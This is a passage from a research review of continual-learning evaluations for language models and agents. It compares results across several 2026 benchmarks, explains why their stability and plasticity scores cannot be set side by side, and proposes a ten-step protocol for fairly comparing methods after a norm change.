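*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares memory systems that don't change the model's weights, using streams of coding, research and language tasks. In its controlled streams, the systems can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks in later ones. Its naive streams don't guarantee this. The naive streams showed little difference between the systems, and the controlled streams separated them more clearly. Systems can therefore score about the same on a benchmark because its tasks gave them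 nothing to reuse.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests eight methods on four kinds of change, mostly with the same model, Qwen3-8B. Different methods did well on different kinds of change.

When the model learned tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. SDFT is a form of distillation in which the model from the previous stage acts as the teacher. GEPA's accuracy on the financial questions rose by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

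The experiment on changed facts is the closest to norm drift because it scores changed and unchanged facts separately. The methods learned from updates to Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with an F1 of only 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, even though it had been the most reliable method across the three subjects. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gained less than GEPA on changed facts, averaging 1.6 points above the baseline, but it didn't lose unchanged ones. The paper describes reinforcement learning as the most effective way to update knowledge, which is true only if retention counts as well. The methods also learned from different material, since most received 500 questions with answers, while two that compress documents received full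 articles.

In the third setting, the model predicted from company reports whether a share price would rise, training on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. GRPO got worse, probably because the rewards were so noisy. SDFT's average accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But that average covers fewer years as training proceeds, falling from five to one, so part of the rise may be due to which year was left.

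In the fourth experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program. ACE raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% with a 32-billion-weight model. Supervised fine-tuning raised it from 0% to 40.0% with the 8-billion-weight model, which was trained on examples from a stronger model. Because the models and training material differed, these results don't show which method is better.

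### Scores that cannot be set side by side

Researchers use "stability" and "plasticity" for quite different measurements. *Continual Learning Bench* divides its gain into stability and plasticity according to when a problem appears. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) instead measures how much each stage of learning changes the scores on current and earlier tasks.

| Source | Stability | Plasticity |
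|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Benefit of memory on the first problem after each change | Benefit of memory on later problems, before the next change |
| *From a Prompt to Repertoires* | Change in earlier tasks' scores during each stage | Change in the current task's score during its stage |
| *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* | Losses on each task group before and after its own training block | Gain on each group by the end of its block |
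| *PEFT-Arena* | Score on general tests | Score on the target subject |
| Nisioti and colleagues | Reward lost on each task by the end of the run | Reward on each task just after training on it |

The same system can score differently under these definitions. Suppose an assistant remembers the old calendar norm perfectly, and the next request is a reversed case. A test on the old labels would count the assistant as stable, but *Continual Learning Bench* would give it negative stability, because its memory made it do worse than it would have with no memory.

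Results can differ even on identical tasks because there is more than one way to measure changes in performance. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* uses the same three subjects as *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, which reports backward transfer. If a model scores 60% on tool use after learning it, then 50% and 55% after the next two stages, its backward transfer on that task is −5. The stage-by-stage measure, which compares each score with the previous one, gives −10 and then +5.

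Stability and plasticity scores in *Continual Learning Bench* are also hard to compare across its tasks. The formula weights stability by the share of problems that come first after a change. Both tasks have three stages, but this share is 3 out of 12 in the sales task and 3 out of 90 in the radio task, so stability in the radio task could hardly exceed 4%. The paper reports 13.5% for one system, so that figure probably leaves out the weighting.

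Several other score comparisons would also mislead. A 25.4% gain in *Continual Learning Bench* is a share of the possible improvement, while GEPA's average plasticity of +6.2 in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* is in percentage points. Nisioti and colleagues set the top of the scale in each setting at the best method's learning accuracy, so adding a stronger method would lower the other methods' scores in that setting. Their order within the setting would stay the same, but their order by average score across settings could change.

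Comparing patterns across studies is safer than comparing scores. In two studies with different models, tasks and definitions, GEPA learned quickly and then lost much of what it had gained. That agreement is better evidence of how GEPA behaves than either study's figures alone.

### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair comparison after a norm change would include the following steps.

1. Test a frozen copy of the system on the updated labels. A score of 95% has little meaning if the frozen copy gets the same, and in *PEFT-Arena* the untouched model sometimes did better than the fine-tuned one.
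2. Report unchanged and reversed cases separately, so that the mix of cases does not decide the ranking. Unchanged cases that resemble the reversed ones should have their own score.
3. Include changes of several sizes and kinds, with at least one true reversal. ES did well overall but could not learn some reversals.
4. Make some later tasks depend on earlier ones, since unrelated tasks may not distinguish the methods.
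5. Use several task orders and random seeds, the same ones for every method, and report the uncertainty in the differences between methods.
6. Repeat the test with at least two starting models, and state which weights each method could change.
7. Give every method the same information, storage, compute and number of tuning trials, and report how many updates each made. Tune on different norm changes from those in the final test. For agents with memory, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging gains under a fixed compute budget and comparing them with a frozen memory.
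8. Train any joint reference model only on labels that are currently in force.
9. Plot retention against adoption for every setting of each method, with the same number of settings for each. Two methods that swap places between benchmarks may simply be at different points on similar trade-off curves.
10. Publish the score on each group of cases after each stage, so that others can apply their own definitions of stability and plasticity.

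Even with only five methods, five settings per method, five task orders and three seeds, the full protocol requires 375 training runs for each norm change and starting model. A team that cannot do that many runs should at least test the frozen copy and separate the two groups of cases. Neither step requires extra training, and together they show whether a high score comes from adopting the new norm or from leaving most answers unchanged.
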